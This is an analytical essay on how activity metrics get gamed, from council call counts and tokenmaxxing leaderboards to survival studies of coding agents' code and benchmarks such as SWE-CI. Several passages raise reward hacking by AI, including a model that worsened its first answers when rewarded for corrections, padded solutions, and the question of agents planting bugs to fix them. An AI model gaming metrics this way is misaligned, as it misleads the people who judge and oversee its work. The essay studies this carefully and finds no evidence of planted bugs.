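Managers can cause this without offering a bonus. Seddon (2009) writes in *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)* that staff who must keep within a prescribed handling time often close a customer's problem instead of solving it, so it comes back later.

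Repeat calls also inflate the count when they become new tickets. In some help-desk software, a customer's reply reopens an old ticket only for a limited time, and after that it starts a new one. The desk can then get credit for solving two problems when it had only one and didn't solve it. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. If a customer receives the wrong form and calls again for the right one, both calls count as handled.

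Unlike the recycling robot, none of these workers undoes anything. The dirt is still on the floor, and the log says it has gone.

### Failure demand

John Seddon, a British management consultant, uses the term *failure demand* for customer requests that arise only because an organisation failed to help or helped badly. *Failure demand* (Walley, Found and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a housing department, where a tenant's first call to ask for a plumber is true demand and a second call to ask when the plumber is coming is failure demand.

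The idea came from Dec Direct, a business that sold computer equipment by phone in the mid-1980s. Another consultant had advised its manager to pay agents a bonus for any sale above about £100. Seddon expected agents to look for big orders and treat other callers badly, so he spent three days finding out why people called. About half the calls were about poor service, such as a wrong item, a confusing bill or a part that didn't fit.

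Other services have found large shares too. Walley and colleagues cite an underperforming council that logged two thirds of all contact as waste. They also looked at 111, the National Health Service's phone line for urgent but non-emergency problems, where 45% to 55% of calls ended with advice to see a family doctor or another primary care service. They infer from this advice that people had probably called because they couldn't get an appointment with those services, but nobody asked the callers.

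Seddon goes further and claims that, in general, failure demand makes up 20% to 60% of demand in financial services, up to 80% in utilities, and up to 80% or 90% in councils and police forces. His article gives no data for these ranges, and he runs a consultancy that sells the method he recommends for reducing failure demand. Walley and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the concept, call the claim bold.

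Most failure demand is accidental rework. A benefits office that loses a claimant's documents and asks for them again gains nothing from the second visit. A high share of failure demand is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the service, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone is gaming a target.

A count of work done hides failure demand. The Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, gives the example of a patient who returns because nobody acted on a referral, which makes the second appointment look productive. Walley and colleagues cite a study of eight people's records, each covering one to nine years. Together, they left and re-entered the system 124 times and went through 236 rounds of assessment, treatment and referral, an average of almost 30 each. The sample is too small to tell us much about a national health service, but each round would have counted as activity.

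The failure can also show up in another organisation's figures. Seddon says that mistakes at HMRC, the British tax authority, sent people to councils, advice agencies and the courts. According to Walley and colleagues, many doctors' practices don't record calls from patients who fail to get an appointment, so the practices can't see how much demand they push onto emergency departments. *An Evaluation of Demand Management Practices in UK*, which covers 15 police forces, found no consistent definition of demand among them. Most used the number of calls coming into their control rooms.

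The main weakness of failure demand as a concept is that someone has to decide which contacts are failures. When a resident calls to ask how far a planning application has got, the council may think it serves them well by explaining, but Seddon counts the call as a failure because the resident shouldn't have had to ask. Some repeat contact is good service, as when a doctor wants to see a patient again. The Strategy Unit calls the boundaries fuzzy and doubts that anyone can measure failure demand neatly.

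### The avoidable-contact indicator

From October 2008, the British government required local councils to record "avoidable contact" for a measure called National Indicator 14. The guidance listed five kinds: asking for an explanation of an unclear letter, reaching the wrong department, giving several departments the same information, chasing progress, and calling back about unfinished work, including jobs that staff had closed too early.

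Seddon attacked the indicator within months. He found one county council's reported rate of 15% suspiciously low and concluded that its managers were classifying failures as useful contact. Elsewhere, managers instructed staff to tell customers not to call back, which lowers the count without solving the problem. Seddon has a stake in high figures, and no figure could refute a critic who treats every low one as a mistake. The instruction not to call back is better evidence because its only obvious purpose is to reduce calls.

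The indicator was meant to expose false closures, but false closures could also improve its score. According to *NI 014*, the official summary from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, it compared the number of customer contacts with the number of resolved requests. If a tenant phones three times about one leak, that makes three contacts for one resolved request. But if staff log each call as a separate request and mark each one resolved, the score is a perfect three for three.

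The government dropped the indicator in March 2010. Walley and colleagues report that the public reasons were mainly technical trouble with data collection and the cost of reporting. Some council staff had also been reluctant to report accurately, and councils doubted that the indicator was of much use to them.

Walley and colleagues regret that so few services now study failure demand, but they agree with Seddon that it is a diagnostic tool and a bad performance measure. They are less sure about his advice to measure it only in snapshots, because demand for healthcare changes with epidemics and an ageing population, and occasional snapshots could miss those changes. Continuous figures would show them, but managers find it hard not to act on such figures.

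### Minus 2,000 lines

In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project tried to track engineers' progress by having them fill in a form every Friday with the number of lines of code they had written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics library, QuickDraw, thought the measure was silly. He wanted to make programs as small and fast as possible, and he thought counting lines encouraged "sloppy, bloated, broken code", as his colleague Andy Hertzfeld put it in an account quoted in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012).

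Atkinson had just rewritten the part of QuickDraw that calculates regions of the screen. The new version was about six times faster and some 2,000 lines shorter, so he wrote "-2000" on the form. Shustek (2010), in *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, retells the story with Hertzfeld's permission and adds that the managers stopped asking for the form a few weeks later. It isn't clear that they had seen the point, since Hertzfeld isn't sure how they reacted, according to the passage that a reader copied into a discussion of Slashdot's *How Intuit Manages 10 Million Lines of Code*.

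Atkinson had turned a gross measure into a net one, but the net figure measured value no better. An engineer could also reach minus 2,000 lines by deleting useful code. Atkinson's gain was that the code ran faster, which the form didn't record.

The number of lines written would have been a poor measure of Atkinson's work. Shustek quotes him as saying that smooth code has to be rewritten "from scratch at least five times", and the count would include every version he threw away.

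### Bonuses for fixing bugs

The best-known bonus for fixing bugs is fictional. In a 1995 *Dilbert* comic strip, a boss offers engineers $10 for every bug they find and fix, and one of them announces that he will write enough bugs to buy himself a minivan. The strip shows that readers recognised the incentive at once, but it is not evidence that any company's programmers planted bugs.

Seddon describes a similar, real scheme among engineers who repair power and phone lines. Their managers counted jobs per person per day and often awarded points for each type of repair. He says the engineers concentrated on their income rather than the network, and the number of faults rose. When companies made engineers responsible for their own areas and gave them all the fault data, faults fell by about 40%.

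Seddon doesn't name the company. The redesign changed several things at once, so the 40% can't be the effect of the points alone. Hasty repairs that soon fail would be enough to explain the extra faults, and Seddon doesn't accuse anyone of cutting cables. The remedy resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's restaurant franchise, because an engineer who looks after one area has to deal later with any bad joints they made there.

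Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. An outsider usually can't put a flaw into the product, which removes most of the incentive to create flaws and then get paid for reporting them. Paying testers who can't edit the code would have the same effect inside a company, unless a tester and a programmer agreed to split the money.

### Reopen rates and rework rates

A manager can keep a count and put a second figure next to it. For tickets, the usual choice is the *reopen rate*, the share of closed tickets that customers open again. If every repeat call reopened its old ticket, the careful worker would have a rate of 10% and the quick one 75%, so it would be clear that the quick worker was not a top performer.

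The rate doesn't count customers who give up. If two thirds of the quick worker's unhappy customers never call back, the rate drops to 25%. If the software logs the remaining calls as new tickets, the rate drops to zero. It also counts harmless reopenings, such as when a customer reopens a ticket by replying "thanks".

DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, added a similar check to its metrics in 2024. One of its older metrics is a gross count of how often a team deploys, or releases changed software to its users. The new *rework rate* is the share of deployments that were unplanned fixes for bugs users had run into.

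The rework rate distinguishes a team that fixes its own mistakes all week from one that ships new features at the same pace. But a team can lower the rate just by increasing its number of planned deployments. A team with 90 planned deployments and 10 emergency fixes has a rework rate of 10%. If it splits every planned deployment in two, it has 180 planned deployments and the same 10 fixes, so the rate falls to 5.3% with no improvement in the software. Holding a fix back for the next planned release also lowers the rate, but users have the bug for longer.

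The rework rate also leaves out code that a team or a coding agent discards before release. It counts a deliberately planted bug the same as an accidental one, and it doesn't show where either came from. Finding the source requires tracing the bug to the change that introduced it.

### Tokens

A *token* is a small piece of text, about three quarters of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies usually charge by the token, so employers have figures on token use. In 2026, some large technology companies began to treat high use as a sign of a productive employee. Staff responded by using as many tokens as they could, which people called *tokenmaxxing*.

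A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's model Claude, Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used just over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Munis estimates that this user's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

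At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, Meta's total token use would have cost about $300 million. In *The Pulse*, Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices and perhaps something over $100 million after discounts. All three figures are estimates, not Meta's actual bill.

The total doesn't show how much of the token use was waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, as anyone could see from their prompts. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

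The board went down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. A notice on the page said the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had decided to close it without a request from the company, while Gergely attributes the closure to the backlash on social media. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted heavy use all along, because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, the records Meta collected also included requests for things the engineers didn't want.

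Gergely's interviews elsewhere give examples of the needless work. A Microsoft engineer worried about job security asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and had it prototype features they never meant to work on. At Salesforce, a widget showed employees their own spending next to the minimum they were expected to spend, at one point $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another. Some asked the AI to build whole products unrelated to their jobs. Many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising, even though nobody is trying to spend the most.

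Amazon's Kirorank ranking scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI development platform. The *Financial Times* reported in May that employees were running AI agents on needless tasks to climb the ranking. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who automated the prompts and called maximising them "the most fun I've had at work".

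Amazon closed Kirorank on 29 May and told Fortune (2026) that it had only been a beta version that some employees used. Amazon announced internally that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the ranking had begun with "good intentions" but had raised costs, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. A spokesperson said it was never a formal or approved tool. These statements can all be true, but it would be odd for Amazon to disown a ranking that had met its goal.

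Tokenmaxxing is invented work. It has more in common with the language model that padded its solutions with empty steps than with agents that undo their own work. Nobody at Meta or Amazon had to break something and then repair it. The Microsoft engineer did throw prototypes away, but the tokens would have counted the same if the features had shipped.

A token count has no net version, because tokens are an input and their use can't be reversed. An employer has to look at what the tokens produced instead. Employees also don't pay for the tokens, so inventing a task takes them only a few minutes of typing.

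Companies can cap spending on AI. Uber set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*. But a cap restrains useful work as well as useless work. Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, would prefer to rank engineers by output. That is sound advice as long as output isn't measured in lines of code. By late July, companies were turning away from rewarding high AI use because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

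### When activity counts are useful

Activity counts are easy to collect and available immediately, while the value of a piece of software may take a year to appear and is hard to credit to one person. Counts can also encourage people to try new ways of working. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, was worried by Amazon's ranking but thought most people wouldn't change how they work without an incentive.

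Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, seems to have used its token count sensibly. It renamed its 2025 token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete over it. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, which has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in its own systems. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are building, which would be awkward for anyone using tokens just to look productive. This is the company's own account, and some employees may still have wasted tokens.

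A count is harmless if nothing depends on it and staff believe that. Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* they thought managers were watching it anyway. The worker whom Tech Newsday reported cheating had been criticized in a performance review for using AI too little.

Amazon still defends the careful use of token and line counts, though it called them "deeply flawed" in a memo to its software engineers published in October 2026. Terk Terkowitz, the senior engineer who introduced the memo, wrote that making targets of them could drive up costs and complexity, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. According to the memo, the counts are still useful because they have correlated well with the results that matter. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they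 still count*, notes that Amazon also tracks code changes and reviews. If those are among the results, the correlation is partly between one measure of activity and another.

The memo's advice to managers is better than its statistics. It advises them to look at the tenth of users who use AI least to find out why, and at the tenth who use it most to check whether delivery has risen to match. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should explain why, and Amazon will treat that as "a finding, not a failing".

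Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Developers can easily game this target with one pointless prompt a week, but further prompts that week don't raise the figure. Another measure, "normalised deployments", tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, so Amazon has to decide what counts as useful.

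## How much of their own work coding agents undo

One way to judge whether AI-written code was useful is to check whether it is still there a few weeks later. *Churn* is code that someone changes or deletes soon after it is written. An agent that created work for itself would cause churn, but so would ordinary mistakes and experiments.

### Churn across all code

The analytics firm GitClear (2024) counts a line as churn if someone reverts or updates it less than two weeks after it was written. It projected from 153 million changed lines written between 2020 and 2023 that churn in 2024 would be double its level in 2021, before AI assistants spread. A later study by GitClear and GitKraken covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports that AI helped with about a quarter of the commits (saved sets of changes) in that study. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told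 LeadDev it was encouraging that churn had risen "only somewhat".

A churn total over all code doesn't show who wrote the churned lines. GitClear's early reports compared the periods before and after the release of the AI assistant Copilot, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), a slide deck that uses GitClear's data, takes its yearly AI adoption figures from developer surveys. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) object that without traces of Copilot use, GitClear can't rule out other causes. They cite a study by Xiao and colleagues of projects with explicit traces of AI use, which found no significant change in churn after the projects adopted AI.

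Suppose churn at a company rises from 4% to 6%, and AI now writes half the code. GitClear's total would be the same in three different cases. The AI's lines may churn at 8% while people's stay at 4%. Both may churn at 6% because the company has started releasing software more often. Or the AI's lines may churn at 4% and people's at 8%, because agents keep rewriting what people wrote.

GitClear has since collected more direct data. Its *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* uses records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code of how much each developer used them. *AI Research Background*, also from GitClear, summarises research from January 2026 in which heavy AI users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users. They also produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code, so their churn per durable line was between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear attributes part of the productivity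 gap to differences between the developers who use AI heavily and those who don't. The figures are per developer, so they still don't separate the lines an AI wrote from those its user typed.

### Following a line after the merge

Coding agents are easier to trace than assistants that complete a line as someone types. Agents often submit their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes to a project, and many sign them with a bot account or a co-author line. Researchers can identify these pull requests and follow each line after the project *merges* it (accepts it into the main code).

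The study uses *survival analysis*, a method from medicine, to measure how long each line of code lasts between the merge and the first later commit that changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends, and the newest have had little time to change. A *survival curve* accounts for this by counting each line only while it was under observation.

Suppose a study follows 100 lines, and 10 of them change in the first month. Another 30 are so new that the study ends before their second month, which leaves 60. If 6 of those change in the second month, 90% survive it, so the curve stands at 90% × 90% = 81% after two months. Counting 16 changed lines out of 100 would give 84%, which is too high because 30 of the lines weren't followed into a second month.

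The *hazard ratio* compares how fast two groups change. If 5 of every 1,000 untouched human-written lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.2 means that 6 of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines do. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code lasts longer. Researchers report a range around each ratio, called the 95% confidence interval. If the range includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

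Survival is closer to a net measure than a count of lines written is, because it reflects later removals. But it treats every change alike, whether the line was wrong, someone renamed a variable, or the program gained a feature.

### Three studies with different answers

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,560 commits from people and the same number from each of five agents, and checked them after three days, one week and three weeks. Each time, people's commits were more likely than any agent's to have kept every line they added, though the differences were small.

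A large change is less likely than a small one to survive with every line intact. In Popescu and colleagues' data, the median pull request had about 60 changed lines if a person opened it and 376 if it came from Claude Code. If each line independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, a set of 60 would survive intact 89% of the time and a set of 376 only 47% of the time. Size can't explain the whole result, because pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were about as small as people's. The researchers also tracked changes from an agent's first commit, so changes that a reviewer asked for before the merge could count against the agent.

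Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Comparing lines within the same project, they found no clear difference in how long agents' and people's lines survived (the hazard ratio for agents was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45). Overall, 75.8% of agents' lines survived to the end of the study, against 65.6% of people's, but agents' lines were younger on average and had had less time to change.

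Xia and Miller did find that commits correcting something changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code also fared worse in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with a hazard ratio about 6% higher for every ten additional percentage points. Those projects may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that review would have prevented the changes.

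The third study is more favourable to agents. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the "disposable code hypothesis", that projects merge agents' code quickly but soon change or delete it. They compared agents' and people's lines within 215 projects. When they weighted every pull request equally, agents' lines changed later than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The difference was no longer significant when they weighted every line equally instead.

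### Eighty-eight ways to analyse the same lines

In a second study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such results depend on the method. They took the same 854,139 lines, which 2,802 pull requests had added to the 215 projects, and analysed them in 88 ways. They separated agents whose work developers start and supervise (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) from Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer that takes on whole tasks. All the code dates from before August 2025, so the results describe agents much weaker than today's.

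The groups looked fairly similar by GitClear's two-week standard. In the earlier study, 8.3% of lines from supervised agents changed within 14 days of the merge, compared with 12.0% of lines from Devin and 9.6% of lines from people.

The first choice was how to recognise a line later. Some methods use its line number. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of the file, line 50 becomes line 60, and these methods can record a change that never happened. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes they recorded were real, compared with 99% for a method that tracks the line itself.

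The second choice was whether to include third-party libraries and automatically generated files. Rebuilding a generated file can change all its lines at once. People's pull requests contained 96% of the library and generated lines, most of them in a single file. Including these lines raised the share of lines from people's pull requests that later changed, from 25.0% to 46.5%. It also lowered agents' hazard ratios from about 0.9 to just under 0.4, which made their code look far more durable than people's.

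A third choice, what to count as one unit, moved Devin's result from one side of 1 to the other.

| What counts once | Hazard ratio, supervised agents | Hazard ratio, Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |

Most of the difference between the two weightings for Devin comes from one pull request to a project called pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of those lines changed. Without it, Devin's ratio per line rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Neither weighting is wrong, but Devin's ratio per line mostly reflects this one pull request.

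### How sure anyone can be about Devin

For Devin, the most important choice was how to calculate uncertainty. One commit restyled 128 lines Devin had written so they would pass a project's automatic style check. A method that treats lines as independent counts this single decision as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. That method gives an interval of 0.88–0.91 for Devin's per-line ratio of 0.90. Allowing for lines in the same project changing together widens the interval to 0.43–1.89.

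The next table shows how many of the 22 analyses in each row reached each verdict. "Across" analyses compared an agent's lines with human lines from all projects, and "within" analyses compared them only with human lines from the same project.

| Code and comparison | Lasted longer than people's | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, within | 11 | 10 | 1 |
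| Devin, across | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Devin, across, lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |

A researcher who treated lines as independent would probably conclude that Devin's code gets replaced sooner than people's. Without that assumption, only 3 of the 22 analyses support this conclusion. To see how many such results chance would produce, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests and repeated the analyses 500 times. Three results against Devin were not unusual in the shuffled data. For the supervised agents, the shuffled data rarely produced as many favourable results as the real data did.

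The comparison within projects found no difference between Devin's code and people's, but only 31 projects contained both, so the method could reliably detect a difference only if one changed about three times as fast as the other. The favourable result for supervised agents comes mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than human lines in the same projects. For Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the intervals all included 1, which is consistent with no difference.

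### Why the studies disagree

Rahman and colleagues also ran approximations of the other studies' methods on their own data, which helps to show where the studies disagree about agents and where they differ in method. Using a version of Popescu and colleagues' approach, they found that 91.7% of people's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code and 88.6% for Devin. Codex and Copilot had higher rates than people, at 93.2% and 96.1%. When they compared each agent only with people in the same projects, only Copilot clearly differed, and its code lasted longer.

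Much of agents' apparent weakness in pooled data may therefore come from where people use them. Devin, for instance, worked mostly in projects with more contributors than the rest. If an agent works mainly in fast-changing projects, its code will look short-lived even if it is as good as everyone else's.

Xia and Miller had already compared code within projects, and Rahman and colleagues agree with them on the main question. Rahman and colleagues' version of Xia and Miller's method gave a ratio of 0.92, which also wasn't significantly different from 1.

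The studies agree less about bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues got a ratio of 0.68 when they identified fixes by keywords in commit messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. The second figure deserves more weight, because the models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and the keyword labels did much worse. It is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. But neither of Rahman and colleagues' ratios was statistically significant, and in a separate count, fixes made up about a quarter of the commits that changed code, whether an agent or a person had written that code. It is plausible that agents' code gets more bug fixes, but this still needs confirmation.

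### Who changes the agents' code

In Rahman and colleagues' data, people wrote 87.7% of the commits that later changed agents' code. When an agent changed agent-written code from another pull request, the code was nearly always its own. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed lines Devin had written.

Combining two of their figures gives a rough estimate of how much of its own merged work an agent goes back and changes.

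| | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that changed by the end of the study | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Share of those changes made by the agent that wrote the line | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Lines that the agent itself changed | 1.7% | 1.2% |

An agent that mostly undid and redid merged code would have much higher figures in the last row. The estimate covers only first changes and misses changes that an agent made under a developer's name.

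Xia and Miller found that agents played a much larger role, making nearly half of the changes to lines that agents had written. About 24% of those lines changed during the study, so agents must have changed roughly 12% of them, though the agent that changed a line was not always the one that wrote it. Xia and Miller chose projects that used agents steadily and followed them until May 2026, five months longer than Rahman and colleagues did. They also counted a commit as an agent's if it listed an agent as co-author. When Rahman and colleagues tried that rule, people's share of the commits fell only from 87.7% to 83.7%, so the choice of projects and the later period probably explain more of the difference. If so, agents now do a larger share of the maintenance than they did in 2025.

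Most of these figures also omit whatever an agent undoes before the merge. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, looked for commits that reverse earlier ones in 33,580 pull requests by agents. They found at least one in 2.66% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They read 500 of these commits, and the most common reasons for the reversals were side effects and overengineering (22.3%) and code that didn't work correctly (22.1%).

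Copilot had the highest rate of reversals, although its merged code lasted longest in Rahman and colleagues' data. These results are compatible because a mistake that someone reverses before the merge can't shorten the life of merged code. A low rate of reversals may just mean that a developer fixed the problems before opening the pull request.

### Long runs with many agents

Most pull requests on public projects are small jobs, but two companies have described what happened when they left many agents working on one large program for a long time.

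Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in January 2026 that it had first given its agents equal status and let them divide up the work themselves. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the code kept changing for long periods without progress. Cursor got better results after it assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out the plans.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. When the copies tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working on different bugs by having an existing compiler handle most of the files. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, so he added stricter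 automatic tests.

A gross count of fixes would have overstated the progress of both projects. If sixteen agents each fix the same bug, that counts as sixteen fixes, and a fix that breaks a feature makes another fix necessary. Neither company described agents doing this to gain anything. Cursor's agents seem to have had no one in charge of the hard parts, and Carlini's were interfering with each other's work. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, each covers a single project, and neither gives figures for how much code the agents threw away.

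### Has an agent planted a bug to fix it?

None of these studies or accounts reports a coding agent planting a bug to get credit for fixing it. The rework they describe looks like ordinary revision and mistakes. But they weren't designed to detect planted bugs, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that agents never plant them.

Devin returns to its own lines quickly, at a median of 2.8 days after the merge. An agent that planted bugs and then fixed them would probably also return soon, but when one of the researchers read 20 of Devin's return commits, 14 belonged to the original job. Seven of those continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series of similar pull requests.

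When Devin returned to its own code, its changes were also less likely to be bug fixes than people's changes to that code. The language models labelled 14% to 16% of agents' changes to Devin's code as fixes, compared with 23% to 26% of people's. If Devin had been planting bugs to repair, we would expect the opposite. For the supervised agents, the language models found no difference. The keyword rules labelled more of the agents' changes as fixes, but those rules were often wrong.

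The most suspicious pattern comes from a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. The odds that a pull request would need a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high if it came from an agent, and about 70% of the fixes came from the same agent. A manager who counted both features and fixes would credit that agent twice. But this pattern would arise even without planted bugs, because developers often tell the agent that broke something to repair it.

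An agent working on someone's project also has no obvious incentive to plant bugs, because nobody rewards it for each one it fixes. That incentive would have to come from training. A developer who rewarded a model for every bug it fixed, and let it edit the code beforehand, could teach it to add bugs first. In the closest known case, Abbasloo and Cheng observed that a reward for corrections encouraged a model to make its first answers worse. The fair test for code would be to train a model with and without a reward for each fix, and compare how many bugs it introduces.

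### The case for disposable code

Some churn is useful. When an agent can write a working version of a feature in minutes, a team can try three designs and delete two, as the programmer with the 400-line prototype did. This may partly explain why GitClear's heavy AI users produced both more churn and more durable code. An *MIT Technology Review* article that GitClear lists among its press coverage reports that most engineers have produced roughly 10% more durable code since 2022, probably because of AI, although several measures of code quality fell sharply.

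Long survival also doesn't prove that code is good. A function that nobody uses can stay unchanged for years, while a popular one keeps changing because people want it to do more. In a study by Sawada and colleagues, also summarised by Rahman and colleagues, later commits to AI-generated files mostly extended features, while those to human files mostly fixed bugs. An agent rewarded for code survival could do well by writing code that nobody needs to change.

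The main objection to disposable code is that writing it is only part of the work. Xia and Miller argue that agents have made code much faster to produce, but reviewing it still takes as long as a person needs to understand it. If an agent writes a feature in ten minutes and a colleague spends an hour reviewing it, deleting it a week later wastes that hour. Their data suggest that agents' code also creates work for people after the merge. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction were 8.6% higher.

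The argument for disposable code is therefore strongest for drafts that an agent throws away before anyone has to review them. Once a project has merged the code, other people may have built on it, and removing it means checking their work too.

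## How to measure net effect, and how net measures are gamed

Rahman and colleagues showed that studies of how long code survives can reach opposite conclusions about the same lines, depending on how researchers measure survival. Anyone using a net measure must choose which stock to measure, what baseline to compare it with, how long to wait, and whom to hold responsible for losses. For a robot vacuum, the stock could be the number of clean squares or the weight of dust on the floor. The baseline could be Monday morning's floor, or the floor as it would look after a week without cleaning. The owner could check on Friday evening or after the weekend. They could also subtract all new dirt from the robot's score, or only the dirt it dumped itself.

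### Which stock: tests that must keep passing

A common stock in software is the set of tests a program passes, where each test runs part of the program and checks the result. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on GitHub, uses two lists of tests for each task. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. The agent gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, so a repair that fixes the reported problem but breaks a login test earns nothing. This is stricter than a net count, which would give four points to an agent that fixed five tests and broke one.

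SWE-bench checks only a single change. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) objects that a brittle repair and a well-designed one can pass the same tests, and that the difference appears only when someone has to build on the code. Each task in its benchmark starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a real later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code to meet them, and the tests run again. The paper describes 100 tasks, but the published release contains 226, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

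Let n(c) be the number of tests that version c of the code passes, c₀ the starting version and c* the target. If the code passes at least as many tests as it did at the start, its score is

a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / [n(c*) − n(c₀)],

and if it passes fewer, the score is

a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / n(c₀).

Suppose the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 120. Code that passes 110 scores 0.5, and code that passes 90 scores −0.1. A score of 1 means the agent has closed the whole gap, and −1 means it has broken everything that used to work.

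The final result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of these scores over all rounds. Round i has weight gⁱ, where g is at least 1, and later rounds count for more when g is above 1. For example, one agent might score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 over four rounds, while another starts higher but declines, scoring 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. With g = 1, both average 0.625. With g = 2, the first gets 0.82 and the second 0.55. Among the real models tested, those from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI fell in the ranking as g increased, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

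An agent that breaks a test in one round and repairs it in the next lowers its average, so EvoScore doesn't reward cycles. But gains can offset losses, so an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others scores the same as one that does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks in which the agent never broke a passing test. This share was below 25% for most of the 20 models they tried, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%.

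These figures look worse than they are, because small risks add up over many rounds. If every task ran for 20 rounds, an agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would finish only 23% of the tasks without breaking anything. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company in every case, and all the models date from March 2026 or earlier.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a similar benchmark, tested 12 models on streams of related tasks. Overall scores fell from more than 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when each task had to build on the agent's earlier work.

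### Which baseline: what would have happened anyway

The simplest baseline is the state at the start, but some of the change since then may have nothing to do with the agent. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that when an agent does badly on the fifth task in a sequence, the cause may be the code it inherited or the difficulty of the task itself. The paper instead measures the paired change in later agents' performance on agent-written code, which separates the effect of the code from the difficulty of the task.

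Job training shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose two training centres each enrol 100 unemployed people.
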